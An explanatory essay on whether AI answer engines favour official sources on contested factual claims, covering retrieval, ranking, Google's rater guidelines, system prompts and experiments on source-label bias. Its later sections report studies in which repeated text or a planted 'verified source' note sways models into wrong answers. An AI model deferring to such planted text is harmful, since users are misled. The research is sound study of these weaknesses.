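# Do AI Answer Engines Favour Official Sources on Contested Factual Claims?

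## What it means for an answer engine to privilege official sources

An AI answer engine is a system that searches for documents and writes a single answer from them, usually with citations. ChatGPT with web search switched on is one. So are Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI Overviews that sit above Google's ordinary results. The habit of looking things up this way has spread fast: 38% of respondents to an international survey had used generative AI to get information in the past week, up from 11% in 2024, according to Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*. (Some of them will have asked a chatbot that answered from memory and searched for nothing, so the figure is a little generous for answer engines proper.)

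The engines rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes its answer using retrieved documents. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. The system breaks the user's question into narrower searches, runs them, ranks the results and passes a handful of texts to the model, which writes a short summary with links. In the paper's test of 55,936 queries on six such engines, the average answer cited 4.3 pages, while a first page of Google or Bing results listed about ten. Someone reading ten links can see for themselves that a ministry and a human-rights group disagree, while someone reading only the summary depends on whether and how the engine reports the disagreement.

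Privileging official sources matters most for contested claims, which are factual claims that identifiable parties dispute, whether or not the evidence favours one of them. An engine privileges official sources on such a claim if it gives the official account a better place in the answer than it would give the same account, backed by the same evidence, from an unofficial source. This is hard to test, mostly because nobody can directly observe how the engine would have treated the same account from an unofficial source.

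### Who counts as official

An official source is a government, public body or company speaking for itself. That covers speakers with very different claims to belief.

A finding that answer engines favour "official sources" means little until one knows which kinds of source the researchers counted as official. A ministry defends a policy, and in disputes over land or rights it is often a party with a stake in which answer people believe. A court writes after hearing both sides and gives reasons that outsiders can check, but it belongs to a particular state, so its independence from the ministry does not make it neutral in a dispute over who owns the territory where it sits. Statistical agencies publish their methods, but someone still decides what to count, and a census form with no box for a minority cannot produce figures for it. Police are often the first source on an incident, and for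 some hours the only one, including when the incident is something police officers did. A company may hold the only records about its own product and also have the most money at stake in what they show.

The words "speaking for itself" matter too, because most audits (studies that put a fixed set of questions to a system and score the answers or citations) classify sources by web address, which doesn't separate a government's own statements from other material it hosts. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Government websites received 33% of the citations that went to the 25 most-cited domains, which the paper calls "a clear and relatively strong reliance on official sources." But those 25 domains received under a quarter of all citations, so their government sites account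 for about 7.9% of the total. Less-cited government sites would add to that figure. Nearly half of the 7.9% went to PubMed Central and PubMed, a library and an index that the US government runs for research papers, most of them by scientists who do not speak for it. The remaining 4% or so went to the Environmental Protection Agency, the White House, NASA and a few others.

An audit that classifies sources by domain can also make the opposite error and miss official accounts. If a local paper prints a police statement word for word, the audit will count it as journalism.

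### Three kinds of contested claim

Suppose a government clears a village to build a reservoir, and an association of former villagers disputes the government's account. The two sides could disagree about quite different things.

A contested claim may concern a fact that a government denies. For example, a government says that no soldiers entered a village, but satellite images, hospital records and dated videos show that soldiers were there for two days. A good answer reports that soldiers entered and that the government denies it. Presenting the two versions as equally supported would be false balance, because the evidence clearly favours one.

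The dispute could also be about an open fact, where the evidence is incomplete. For example, the government counts four dead, the association counts thirty, and no outside investigator has reached the site. A good answer gives both numbers, attributes them, and explains why nobody can yet tell which is right. An engine that writes only "four people died" or "thirty people died" wrongly presents one party's count as established fact.

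The parties might also agree on every event but disagree about how to classify them. For example, both may accept that families received a notice and a payment and then left, but the government calls this resettlement and the association calls it forced eviction, a term with legal significance in human-rights law. More photographs would not resolve this disagreement. A court ruling might settle the legal classification, at least for people who accept the court's jurisdiction, but it would not settle the moral question.

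Real disputes can move between these types. A government that can no longer deny the soldiers' presence may concede it and argue about what to call the operation. The distinction still matters because favouring official sources has a different effect in each type. When a fact is denied, siding with the government is an error that anyone can check. When the fact is still open, taking the government's side is overconfident. When the dispute is over what to call something, it means adopting one party's vocabulary, and a fact-checker who checked every sentence might find nothing wrong.

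### Four measures of privilege

Citation share, the fraction of an engine's citations that go to one type of source, is the easiest measure to count but almost impossible to interpret on its own. *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026) gives a related figure, that ChatGPT used council or government sources for 81.3% of questions about British towns and cities. The article is a news report on research by Searchable, a company that sells visibility in AI search. The figure is roughly what one would expect if a council page is among the most relevant results for nearly every question about planning or road closures, but it is striking if local newspapers cover most of those subjects just as fully. Interpreting it requires a baseline, some estimate of how often an engine with no bias towards official sources would use them.

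A citation is also weak evidence about whose account the reader gets. An answer can link to a ministry in order to contradict it, or link to a page that doesn't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that search at length and write cited reports. It found that the leading models' links led to on-topic pages more than 80% of the time, but scores for whether the page supported the claim ranged from 24% to 77% across all the models. Counting citations also misses answers that cite no website, which made up 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's in the audit by Zhang and colleagues.

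A more direct measure is the side taken when documents conflict. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave models two tables that disagreed about one attribute of a fictional person, place or organisation, and asked which value was right. They ran each conflict twice, once with no publisher named and once with a source label on each table, such as a government agency on one and a private individual on the other. The preference score is a subtraction:

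source preference = P(A | labels) − P(A | no labels)

where P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the answer in table A. Say a model puts 50% on A when neither table has a label and 70% when A comes from a government agency. The label has then earned 20 points. If the model had already put 65% on A, perhaps because the value looked more typical, the label earned only five, and a study that reported the 70% alone would have credited the government with the rest. The unlabelled run is the baseline, and it comes about as near as anyone can get to the "somebody else" comparison in the definition of privilege. The price is artificiality. The two values are equally plausible by design, so the method imitates an open fact with no evidence on either side and cannot show what a model does when a government denies something well documented.

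Framing is the choice of words, order and omissions that makes one side's account the default. An engine might write: "Four people died when the government resettled the village; activists allege a higher toll." This includes the villagers' version, but the government's number comes first and unattributed, its word "resettled" describes the event, and the other side "alleges". To call this a tilt, an auditor needs to know how the retrieved documents worded it, or how the same engine words a matching case with the roles reversed. If nine in ten of the documents wrote "resettled", the engine may simply have copied them. Researchers have studied framing much less than citations. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) comes fairly close, since it separates how often an engine selects a page from how far the page appears to shape the answer's text and structure, but a page can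 shape a text heavily without tilting it.

Omission should be counted separately from other kinds of framing, because readers who would notice a loaded verb cannot notice a missing account. Every short answer leaves out nearly everything, so omissions have to be measured against a list of the points a fair summary would include, and whoever writes the list should finish it before seeing any answers. It also helps to know at what stage an account was lost. The search may never have found the villagers' association, or the model may have had its statement and not used it. These faults have different remedies, but the published answer looks the same in both cases.

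### A worked example

Suppose someone asks an engine why the villagers left. The engine retrieves ten documents, three of them from official sources. Its answer contains ten citations, six of them to the official pages. Those pages make up 30% of the documents retrieved but receive 60% of the citations, twice their share.

The logic comes from older work on search. In *Quantifying Search Bias*, Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues (2017) studied political searches on Twitter and separated the bias in the pool of relevant tweets (input bias) from the bias in the ranked list that users saw (output bias). They defined ranking bias as output bias minus input bias. Both the pool and the ranking contributed to the bias users saw, and the ranking sometimes reversed the lean of the pool. In the village case, the same subtraction gives 60 − 30, or 30 percentage points added between retrieval and answer.

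The result depends on how one counts citations. Suppose the engine cited each of the three official pages twice, four of the other pages once, and the remaining three never. Zhang and colleagues count each page once per answer. By that method, official pages are three of the seven cited, or 43%, which is about 1.4 times their share of the retrieved pages rather than twice. The result could also be due to chance. If each of the ten citations fell on a retrieved page at random, official pages would receive six or more about 5% of the time, so an auditor with a hundred questions should expect a handful of such answers even from an engine that does not favour official pages.

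Even a tilt that survives recounting and repetition does not prove bias, because the official pages may be better. Suppose a careful reader goes through all ten documents with the publishers' names hidden and finds that five answer the question, with dates and records, and that three of those five are official. Official pages then make up 60% of the useful pages, the same as their share of the citations, so the engine has no tilt relative to the useful pages. If only one of the five useful pages were official, the same six citations would be three times what the evidence warranted. The citation counts are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires a separate judgement about the quality of the pages. That judgement is itself open to argument. There are serious reasons to trust institutions that keep records and answer for mistakes, but "quality" may in practice mean sounding official,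 which is also a serious concern.

The baseline of three in ten is not neutral either, because the engine chose those ten documents. If official pages made up only a tenth of the relevant pages on the web, retrieval had already tripled their share before the model began writing. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), which followed the same questions daily for 90 days, found that most of the variation in citations arises in retrieval. An auditor who starts from the retrieved documents learns about the writing stage but may miss the larger effect.

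Auditors often cannot see the documents an engine retrieved. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, examined about 14,000 logged answers from spring 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited around ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four, so an auditor can compare the two sets. OpenAI's logs matched its citations almost perfectly, and the researchers suspect this was because the logs listed only the pages the model cited. If the village calculation used logs like these, the official share of "retrieved" pages would roughly equal the official share of citations, whatever the engine actually did. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (2026) used data that ChatGPT's web version transmits during a search to recover both the candidate pages and the selected references, so the comparison is now possible on at least one commercial engine.

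### What "systematically" requires

Answer engines systematically favour official sources only if the same preference appears across engines, topics and languages. A single answer that favours them is anecdotal, and even a hundred such answers from one engine are evidence only about that engine.

The engines differ too much for one to represent the rest. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites an audit that found little overlap between the sources in Google's Search, AI Overviews and Gemini. Topics also differ. Government agencies do much of the air quality monitoring that answers draw on, so a high share of official sources on that topic gives little reason to expect the same on land rights, where a government may be the defendant.

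The evidence is thinnest on language. Schuster and colleagues tested models only in English. Allaham and Diakopoulos kept only English questions relevant to the United States, because they lacked the expertise to judge sources elsewhere. They set aside "Why is Taiwan a country?", which an engine might well answer differently in Chinese and in English, drawing on Beijing's official pages in one language and Taipei's or Washington's in the other. Such an engine would favour official sources in both languages without consistently favouring one government. An audit in one language would make it look as if the engine favoured a particular state, while an audit that pooled the languages and scored only which state came out ahead could find no bias at all.

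## How answer engines find, rank and cite sources

When a reader asks the question from the village example, "why did the villagers leave?", the engine searches for sources, ranks what it finds and writes a paragraph with links. An official account can gain or lose an advantage at each step. Companies publicly describe only some of these steps, so documents or experiments support some of the advantages, while others are only inferences from how such systems usually work.

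### Rewriting the question

Google, in its guide for website owners, calls the first step query fan-out. A model generates several related searches and runs them at the same time. In Google's example, a question about a lawn full of weeds might lead to searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Search Engine Journal reports that a Google search engineer gave the same account on a company podcast and added that the system then combines the results into one answer.

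The choice of searches matters even in the lawn example, where one search assumes chemicals and the other rules them out. For the village, the model might search for the government's phrase, "reservoir resettlement programme", or the association's, "forced eviction reservoir". If it tends to pick the phrase that was most common in its training text, governments have an advantage, because they publish a great deal about their own programmes. This is an inference, and no developer documents such a tendency. A fan-out that included both phrases would help the association, whose page a single search might miss.

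There is better evidence that wording changes the sources. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary Google Search with AI Overviews and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model. One test made trivial edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's". On a scale where 1 means two identical ranked lists, AI Overviews scored 0.69 when the researchers repeated a query and 0.49 when they edited it. Ordinary search fell only from 0.86 to 0.74. The wording of the answers tended to change along with the sources. Since such small edits can change the sources, swapping "resettled" for "evicted" may well change them more, though the researchers did not test loaded words.

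### Finding candidate pages

An engine can use only the pages it can access. According to the guide, Google's AI features can use a page only if it is in the search index and eligible to appear with a snippet, and its site has not opted out. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a test of this recent opt-out, a switch that lets a site leave the AI features while staying in ordinary search.

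Websites can use a control called Google-Extended to keep their text out of Gemini's training and answers. Ministries have little reason to use such a control, because they want people to read their statements, seldom charge for them, and lose no advertising money when an engine summarises them. News publishers have more reason to opt out. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, CNN, Reuters and *Nature*, that appeared regularly in Google Search and AI Overviews but never in Gemini's citations. All 21 opt out through Google-Extended, as do Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which Gemini also never cited.

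This could matter a lot for the village, because Reuters or the BBC might have sent the only outside reporter, and a small association may publish only on Facebook. An engine that can read neither can still read the ministry's website. But a blog or an overseas human-rights group could also fill the gap, so the ministry would not necessarily benefit. Sites that block Google-Extended were also cited less often in AI Overviews than in ordinary search, even though the block does not apply to AI Overviews. The researchers call this surprising, and it suggests that formal permission alone may not determine which sources an engine uses.

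Having access to a page is not the same as finding it. Search systems generally use two methods, often together. Keyword retrieval scores a page by the query words it contains, and gives more credit for rare words than for common ones. Embedding retrieval converts the question and each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, using a model trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. It then compares the two, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

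similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is the passage's. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated.

A keyword search for "resettlement" will miss a page that uses only the word "eviction". An embedding search will probably find it, because the two words appear in similar surroundings. Google tells site owners in its guide that its systems understand synonyms, so they need not cover every phrasing. A passage that uses the question's own words will usually still score a little higher, but the advantage is smaller than in a keyword search. This helps the government when readers have picked up the word "resettlement" from a press release, but not when they have heard from the villagers and search for "eviction".

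### Links and authority

Hundreds of pages may match a question about a well-known reservoir. To choose among them, a search engine needs some estimate of which sites are worth reading, and the classic estimate comes from links. Sergey Brin and Larry Page, who founded Google, published a formula called PageRank in 1998. In its usual form it is:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

N is the number of pages on the web. The sum runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. The constant d is usually 0.85. PR(p) is the share of visits that page p would get from a reader who clicks links at random 85% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random page. The score of q appears on the right-hand side, so a link from a much-linked page counts for more than one from an obscure page, and a computer has to repeat the calculation until the scores settle.

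An imaginary web has only four pages: the ministry's statement, the villagers' association, a newspaper and a university. The newspaper and the university each link only to the ministry, and the ministry links to the newspaper. The association links to the newspaper and to the ministry, whose statement it wants to rebut. The formula gives the ministry 0.47, the newspaper 0.45, and the association and the university 0.04 each. If the newspaper then adds a link to the association, the association rises to 0.21 and the ministry falls to 0.34, even though nobody has learned anything new about why the villagers left. The ministry's score drops from more than twelve times the association's to about 1.6 times.

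So link-based authority depends heavily on the linking habits of journalists and other well-connected publishers. It also doesn't reflect why people link. The association's link raised the ministry's score, although the association added it to disagree. A real ministry also benefits from the thousands of sites that link to it for passport forms and tax deadlines. When its home page links to a new statement about the reservoir, some of the score from those links passes to the statement, even though none of them was an endorsement of the ministry's account of the village.

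PageRank is only one of the signals a modern search engine uses, and a whole site can also have a reputation. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) describes a practice in which outsiders place their own material on a well-regarded website so that the site's reputation makes it rank higher in search results. Google introduced a policy against this in 2024, which suggests that pages can benefit from the reputation of the site that hosts them.

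Answer engines seem to follow ordinary search only loosely, although Google's guide describes its AI features as resting on its core ranking and quality systems. Across the queries that Grossman and colleagues compared, on average only 18% of the sources returned by either AI Overviews or ordinary search appeared in both. Fan-out alone could explain much of the difference, because the AI feature runs searches other than the one the user typed. The 1,000 most popular websites supplied the top source for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Both AI systems were also less likely than ordinary search to cite government and educational institutions.

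On Google, at least, adding a language model to search seems to have reduced how often answers cite official sources. But this is only relative to ordinary search, which may already have ranked official pages far above their merits. If so, the AI systems could cite them less and still cite them too much.

### Weighing authority against relevance

How much authority matters depends on what it has to compete with. Suppose an engine scores each page like this:

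score = w × relevance + (1 − w) × authority

Here w is relevance's share of the total weight. An official page has a relevance of 0.7 and an authority of 0.9. A community page answers the question better, with a relevance of 0.9, but few sites link to it and its authority is 0.3. All four numbers are invented.

| Weight on relevance | Official page | Community page |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
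| 75% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.72 | 0.84 |

The official page ranks higher whenever relevance has less than 75% of the weight. The community page scores 0.2 higher on relevance but 0.6 lower on authority, so the two tie when relevance counts three times as much as authority. If links from a few newspapers doubled the community page's authority to 0.6, the pages would tie with relevance at 60% of the weight.

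An engineer could choose a weight of 50% as a precaution against spam, without considering governments, and the engine would still rank the less relevant official page first. Outsiders can't tell how close this example is to practice because the companies don't publish their engines' weights. The weights may not even be fixed. Modern ranking systems commonly learn their scoring from data, and a learned system can give authority a lot of weight for a medical question and almost none for a question about a film.

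Dropping a few places in the ranking also matters more in an answer engine than in a list of links. If the association's statement ranks sixth on a page of ten results, readers can still scroll down to it. An answer engine that passes only the top five pages to the model would leave the statement out.

### From shortlist to cited sentence

Many systems rank passages twice. A fast method first narrows the index to perhaps a hundred passages, and then a slower model, called a reranker, processes the question together with each passage and scores how well the passage answers it. A reranker that uses only the text doesn't take inbound links into account, so it could move the community page in the example up the ranking, provided the first method selected that page. It could also repeat the earlier preference if its training data came from people who rated well-known sites highly.

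The engine then fills the model's context, the limited amount of text the model can read at once. It usually takes passages rather than whole documents, so writing that makes sense in short extracts has an advantage. This seems to systematically favour sources that can afford an editor. For example, a ministry with a communications team may have a page headed "Why did residents move?" with a dated two-sentence answer underneath, while the association may have forty pages of testimony that reveal the reason gradually, without stating it in any single paragraph.

 

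Google plays down the effect of formatting. It tells site owners in its guide that they don't need to add special markup, write files for AI systems or break their text into small chunks, and that no page length is ideal. Research on other engines suggests that presentation does matter, and that small sites can use it too. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises experiments in which Aggarwal and colleagues raised the visibility of web pages in generated answers by up to 40% by adding quotations, statistics and citations, with lower-ranked sites gaining the most.

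When writing an answer, the model may have to choose between passages that disagree. Chen and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Wan and colleagues, who gave models real documents that supported opposite answers to contentious questions. The models favoured text that closely matched the question and gave little weight to scientific references or a neutral tone. Putting the question at the top of a document made a model more likely to adopt that document's answer. On that evidence, a ministry gains little from sounding official. The publisher's name may have a separate effect, which experiments with source labels measure directly.

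Citing sources is the last step, and engines can do it in different ways. Some models add a citation marker after each claim as they write. Other systems use a program to find the passage that best matches each sentence of the finished text. This second method can credit the wrong publisher. If a newspaper repeats a ministry's death toll almost word for word, the program may link to either page, regardless of which one the model relied on.

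### What Google asks its raters to reward

Google pays contractors to judge its search results, and it publishes the manual they use. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* that there are about 16,000 of these contractors and that the current edition of the manual, from September 2025, is 182 pages long. The manual is the fullest public statement of what a major search company considers a trustworthy source.

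The manual openly favours official pages on some questions. Google (2025) tells raters that most topics have no single official source, but that where one exists it is "often among the most reliable and trustworthy sources". Few people would object to its example, the government page for renewing a passport, because the government decides how renewal works and its page can hardly be wrong about the procedure for long. That reason doesn't extend to a ministry's account of a contested event, because the ministry doesn't decide what happened.

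Several of the manual's rules would count against the ministry there. Raters should check government pages for harm as they would any others. They should be sceptical of what an organisation writes about itself, particularly where it has a conflict of interest, and should "trust the independent sources" if reputable ones disagree with it. The manual's example of a conflict of interest is a manufacturer reviewing its own product. A government describing its own eviction programme seems similar, but the manual's discussion of trust does not make that comparison, and a rater with a few minutes per page might not make it either.

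Other rules make things harder for the association. Questions about government and society can fall under "Your Money or Your Life", Google's name for topics where bad information could do serious harm, and pages on those topics face the strictest standards. A villager's testimony has value because first-hand experience counts in a page's favour, but on these topics it should agree with well-established expert consensus, which is not obvious when only one side has published any figures. Raters also have to research each site's reputation through news articles, Wikipedia and expert recommendations, and they will find plenty about a ministry but perhaps nothing about a village association. Under the manual, they should not hold this against small community organisations, but the association still lacks the positive evidence that a better-known body would have.

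None of this shows how Google ranks pages. John Mueller of Google wrote in May 2026 that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). Google states in its overview that ratings measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect where a page appears. Rijo adds that, according to court records, the pooled ratings also supply some of those systems' training data. In 2023 Google ran nearly 125,000 side-by-side tests in which raters compared results with and without a proposed change. If raters tend to prefer official pages on civic questions, changes that promote such pages should do better in those tests. The guidelines could plausibly affect rankings in this way, but by how much is unknown.

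The rule about conflicts of interest might also hurt companies' own pages. Chen and colleagues found that AI search engines strongly preferred independent coverage to brands' own websites, more so than Google's ordinary search did. But most of these engines have no known connection with Google's raters, so the manual cannot be the whole explanation.

### What developers tell their models

A developer can also influence the choice of sources through the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Anthropic publishes the core prompts for its Claude apps, and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), in the version of 9 November, has no general rule for ranking sources. It names an official source only for questions about a child's dose of medicine, where Claude should find the product's label and confirm it against an official copy, for instance on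 DailyMed, the US government's label database. As with passports, the question is about the official text itself. The prompt's rules on balance in contested matters cover what Claude should conclude, not whom it should cite.

Claude's published system prompt probably omits the instructions that matter most here, those for web search and citations. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule that no longer appeared in its published prompt. The model explained the rule in detail and added that it also receives separate instructions, including guidelines for web search and citations, that the published text leaves out. A model's description of its own instructions is imperfect evidence, but Claude's ability to describe a rule absent from the public text makes unpublished instructions likely.

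Older documents give some idea of what such guidelines can contain. Search instructions that users extracted from Claude in May 2025 told it to prefer original sources, such as company blogs and government sites, to aggregators, and advised it to skip forums in most cases. For current events and subjective claims, the prompt that xAI published for Grok 4 in July 2025 instead told the model to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that media viewpoints were biased. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public statement of how its models should behave, called for fair descriptions of significant views, particularly those with support from reliable sources, leaving the model to judge which sources are reliable. All three texts are more than a year old, and the companies may have replaced them since.

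The Claude and Grok instructions could have much the same effect in the village case, even though one seems to favour institutions and the other to encourage suspicion of them. A model told to prefer original sources would use the ministry's own statement before a newspaper's report of it. The association's statement is just as original, but the advice to skip forums would exclude it if it appeared only in a forum post. A model told to distrust media viewpoints might discount the newspaper's assessment of the two accounts and rely on what the parties themselves have published, and the ministry will usually have published more. Either way, reporting by the journalist who went to the village and talked to both sides could have less influence on the answer.

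## Experiments in which models choose between government and other sources

When an answer engine picks a ministry's page over a villager's, the choice alone does not show whether the cause was the ministry's name or the page's dates, figures or editing. Experiments can isolate the effect of the name by keeping the text the same and changing only the name attached to it.

Earlier work varied the text of documents rather than their source. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), for example, Wan, Wallace and Klein gave models documents that supported opposite answers. They also asked the models whether a paragraph was convincing, but the replies had little correlation with the models' choices. Two years later, Schuster and colleagues used a similar design to study the effect of the source.

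### Two tables and a birthday

The researchers started with 373 invented people, buildings, companies, events and other entities, each described in a table. They then copied the tables and changed one entry in each copy. For example, Sarah Kim was born on 15 October 1986 in one table and on 14 August 1987 in the other. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables. With no publishers named, the models picked the altered values between 49% and 54% of the time, so neither version looked more plausible.

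The publishers were also fictional, so that no model could draw on a real agency's reputation. They included government bodies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers with typical American titles, private individuals, and social media users with handles like @GrantedMortal7505. The 13 models came from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. All have open weights (anyone can download and run them), and all are much less capable than the models in current commercial engines.

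Each model answered questions such as "What is the date of birth of Sarah Kim?" with A or B. Schuster and colleagues used the probability the model gave each letter, rather than counting its answers, and rescaled the two probabilities to add up to 100%. A model that gave 48% to A, 32% to B and the rest to other text would count as 60% for A. They subtracted the unlabelled figure from the labelled one to get a preference score, then averaged the score over all the pairs and both orders of the tables.

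The order matters because many of the models strongly favour one position. For example, a hypothetical model might put 60% on the first table and 40% on the second when neither is labelled. With labels, it might put 75% on the registry's table when that table is first and 65% when it is second. The registry gains 15 points in the first case (75 − 60) and 25 in the second (65 − 40), so the model's average preference for it is 20 points.

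### Government first, sometimes by very little

Every model preferred a table with any named source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, the overall ranking put government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Agreement between the models' rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.74, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings.

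The ranking held under several changes to the prompt, with W between 0.71 and 0.83 and at least nine models still placing both institutions at the top. When one change removed all mention of sources from the instructions and the unlabelled tables, almost all the models still preferred an institution's table to an unlabelled one, but less strongly. This suggests that part of the original effect came from drawing attention to the labels.

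A model can rank sources consistently even if its preferences are weak. A government label shifted the choices of Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, by 29.6 percentage points against a table with no source, but by only 3.4 points against one from a social media user. A 3.4-point shift would move an evenly split model from 50% to 53.4%, which is a very weak preference for a civil registry over an anonymous account. Larger models may well have stronger preferences, but the finding that "11 of 13 models prefer institutions" doesn't distinguish weak preferences from strong ones.

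The preference also may not be a mistake. Registries record births, and strangers on social media usually don't know when Sarah Kim was born, so a person with nothing else to go on would be sensible to treat the label as evidence. The registry also has no stake in her birthday, whereas a ministry that cleared a village has a stake in why the villagers left. The experiment includes no case like the ministry's, so it shows that models respond to the government label, but not whether they discount it when the government is a party to the dispute.

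All the models also tended to favour newspapers with higher circulation and social media users with more followers. To test whether the models were simply favouring larger numbers, the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article ID numbers, and the preference disappeared. A person's age, sex and academic title had only weak effects, with most models slightly favouring women, older people and people with academic titles.

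Schuster and colleagues also asked all 13 models which of two sources was more credible, for 15 pairings of sources, and compared the answers with the models' behaviour. In 139 of the 195 cases, the stated preference ran in the same direction as the behaviour but was significantly stronger, and in 38 it ran in the opposite direction. An auditor who asks a chatbot how credible government sources are, instead of testing its behaviour, could therefore get an exaggerated or wrong answer.

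### The option to say "can't be answered"

Declining to choose is a reasonable response when two dates are equally plausible and there is nothing to check them against. In a further test, the models could pick "Can't be answered". Eight of the 13 models gave this option less than 10% probability on unlabelled tables, and all three OLMo models gave it 1% or less.

Adding labels had mixed effects on the models that abstained. Qwen2.5 32B's abstention rate fell from 59.4% to 45.8%, as one might expect if naming a source makes a model more likely to answer, but Qwen2.5 14B's rose from 46.2% to 55.9%. The order of preference among sources stayed the same for 11 of the 13 models.

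Even with the third option, the format doesn't let a model report both values and say who gave each, as a good answer engine would when a fact is unsettled. The models also couldn't reason before answering. A model that favours the registry by 20 points when it must pick a letter might still write a fair paragraph, or it might state the registry's date as fact. The probabilities don't show which it would do, and that is mostly what matters to a reader. The tests were also only in English and used American names and newspaper titles.

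### Repetition can outweigh the government label

The preference for government is easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a social media claim with extra support. They varied how that support was arranged and measured how far the preference moved from its level with one table on each side.

| Support for the social media claim | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points |
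| One user, with the same table printed twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points |

Every model favoured the social media claim in both arrangements that printed the table twice, but the government mostly stayed ahead when two users were named above a single table. The number of sources doesn't explain this, because one user repeating a claim is still only one source. The models responded mainly to the second copy of the text. They also favoured a repeated table with no source over a single table with a source.

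Repetition could help either side in answer engines. A campaign can flood the web with copies of a false claim. Ministries have had their words repeated for much longer, through press releases that newspapers print almost unchanged. If an engine retrieves the ministry's statement along with four news stories that copy it, the government's account benefits from both its label and repetition. The villagers' association would need other people to copy its statement to benefit from repetition. The experiment tested repetition only against the government, so this is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one.

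The effect of repetition varies by setting. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) showed models a simulated social media feed and then asked them to rate statements, some of which had appeared in it. Gemma 3 4B rated the repeated statements as truer. Qwen2.5 7B rated them higher on every quality, not only truth. Another model showed no effect on truth and some mild scepticism. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B were both among the 13 models that repetition had swayed in the table experiment. Repetition may affect models more when they choose between two answers on the spot than when they rate a statement.

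### Training a model to ignore the second copy

Telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but for all except the largest Llama model it was not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues therefore tried fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, on Gemma 3 4B. They kept a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to minimise this quantity:

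loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student on the plain prompt) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student on the repeated prompt)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The teacher's prompt always contains each table once. The first term keeps the student's answers close to the teacher's on ordinary prompts, and the second trains the student to give those same answers when one of the tables appears twice. Training used 1,500 conflicts with newspapers and private individuals as the sources. The test used government and social media sources, which did not appear in training.

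Together, the training and a prompt to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition in contests between government and social media from 33.2 points to 7.2. Before the training, repetition turned a 3-point lead for the government into a deficit of about 30 points, but afterwards the government stayed narrowly ahead. In contests between government and no source, the effect fell from 45.9 points to 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%, while the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table.

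The training, meant to remedy one bias, also unintentionally raised the model's preference for government over social media from 3.4 points to 9.1, which is still small. A harder problem is that an engine that discounts similar texts could discard corroboration from unofficial witnesses. If thirty villagers independently describe soldiers at their doors, their statements will look repetitive, but they also corroborate one another. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing duplicates without regard to their sources would be inappropriate in a realistic system. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but add that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people can be more credible than the official view.

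### When the authority is wrong

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, tested whether a source label would make a model abandon a correct answer. Experiments with invented birthdays can't show this, because the birthdays have no right answer. Kumar and Chopra took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and added a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was wrong. In seven of the eight models, the note overturned between 45% and 88% of the correct answers. The eighth, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed no increase in wrong answers.

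The models wrote free-form answers, which removes one objection to the birthday experiment. The wording of the note made a clear difference in the five open-weight models. A hedged suggestion had the least effect and a "verified source" had the most. In most of the models, the same wrong answer also had less effect when it came from a user claiming to be an expert.

Kumar and Chopra then looked for the cause inside the open-weight models. They compared the models' internal activity with and without a source's endorsement, took the average difference as a "direction", and removed that component as the models answered. In three model families, this reduced agreement with the wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points. Removing the corresponding direction for a user's endorsement reduced it by at most 11 points. Training a model to stop agreeing with its users, as many developers now try to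 do, may therefore do little to reduce its deference to sources.

The phrase "verified source" does not refer to a government, however. A model that trusts it is deferring more to a claim that somebody has checked the answer than to a government's authority. The result is worrying for answer engines mainly because anyone can type "verified" on a web page.

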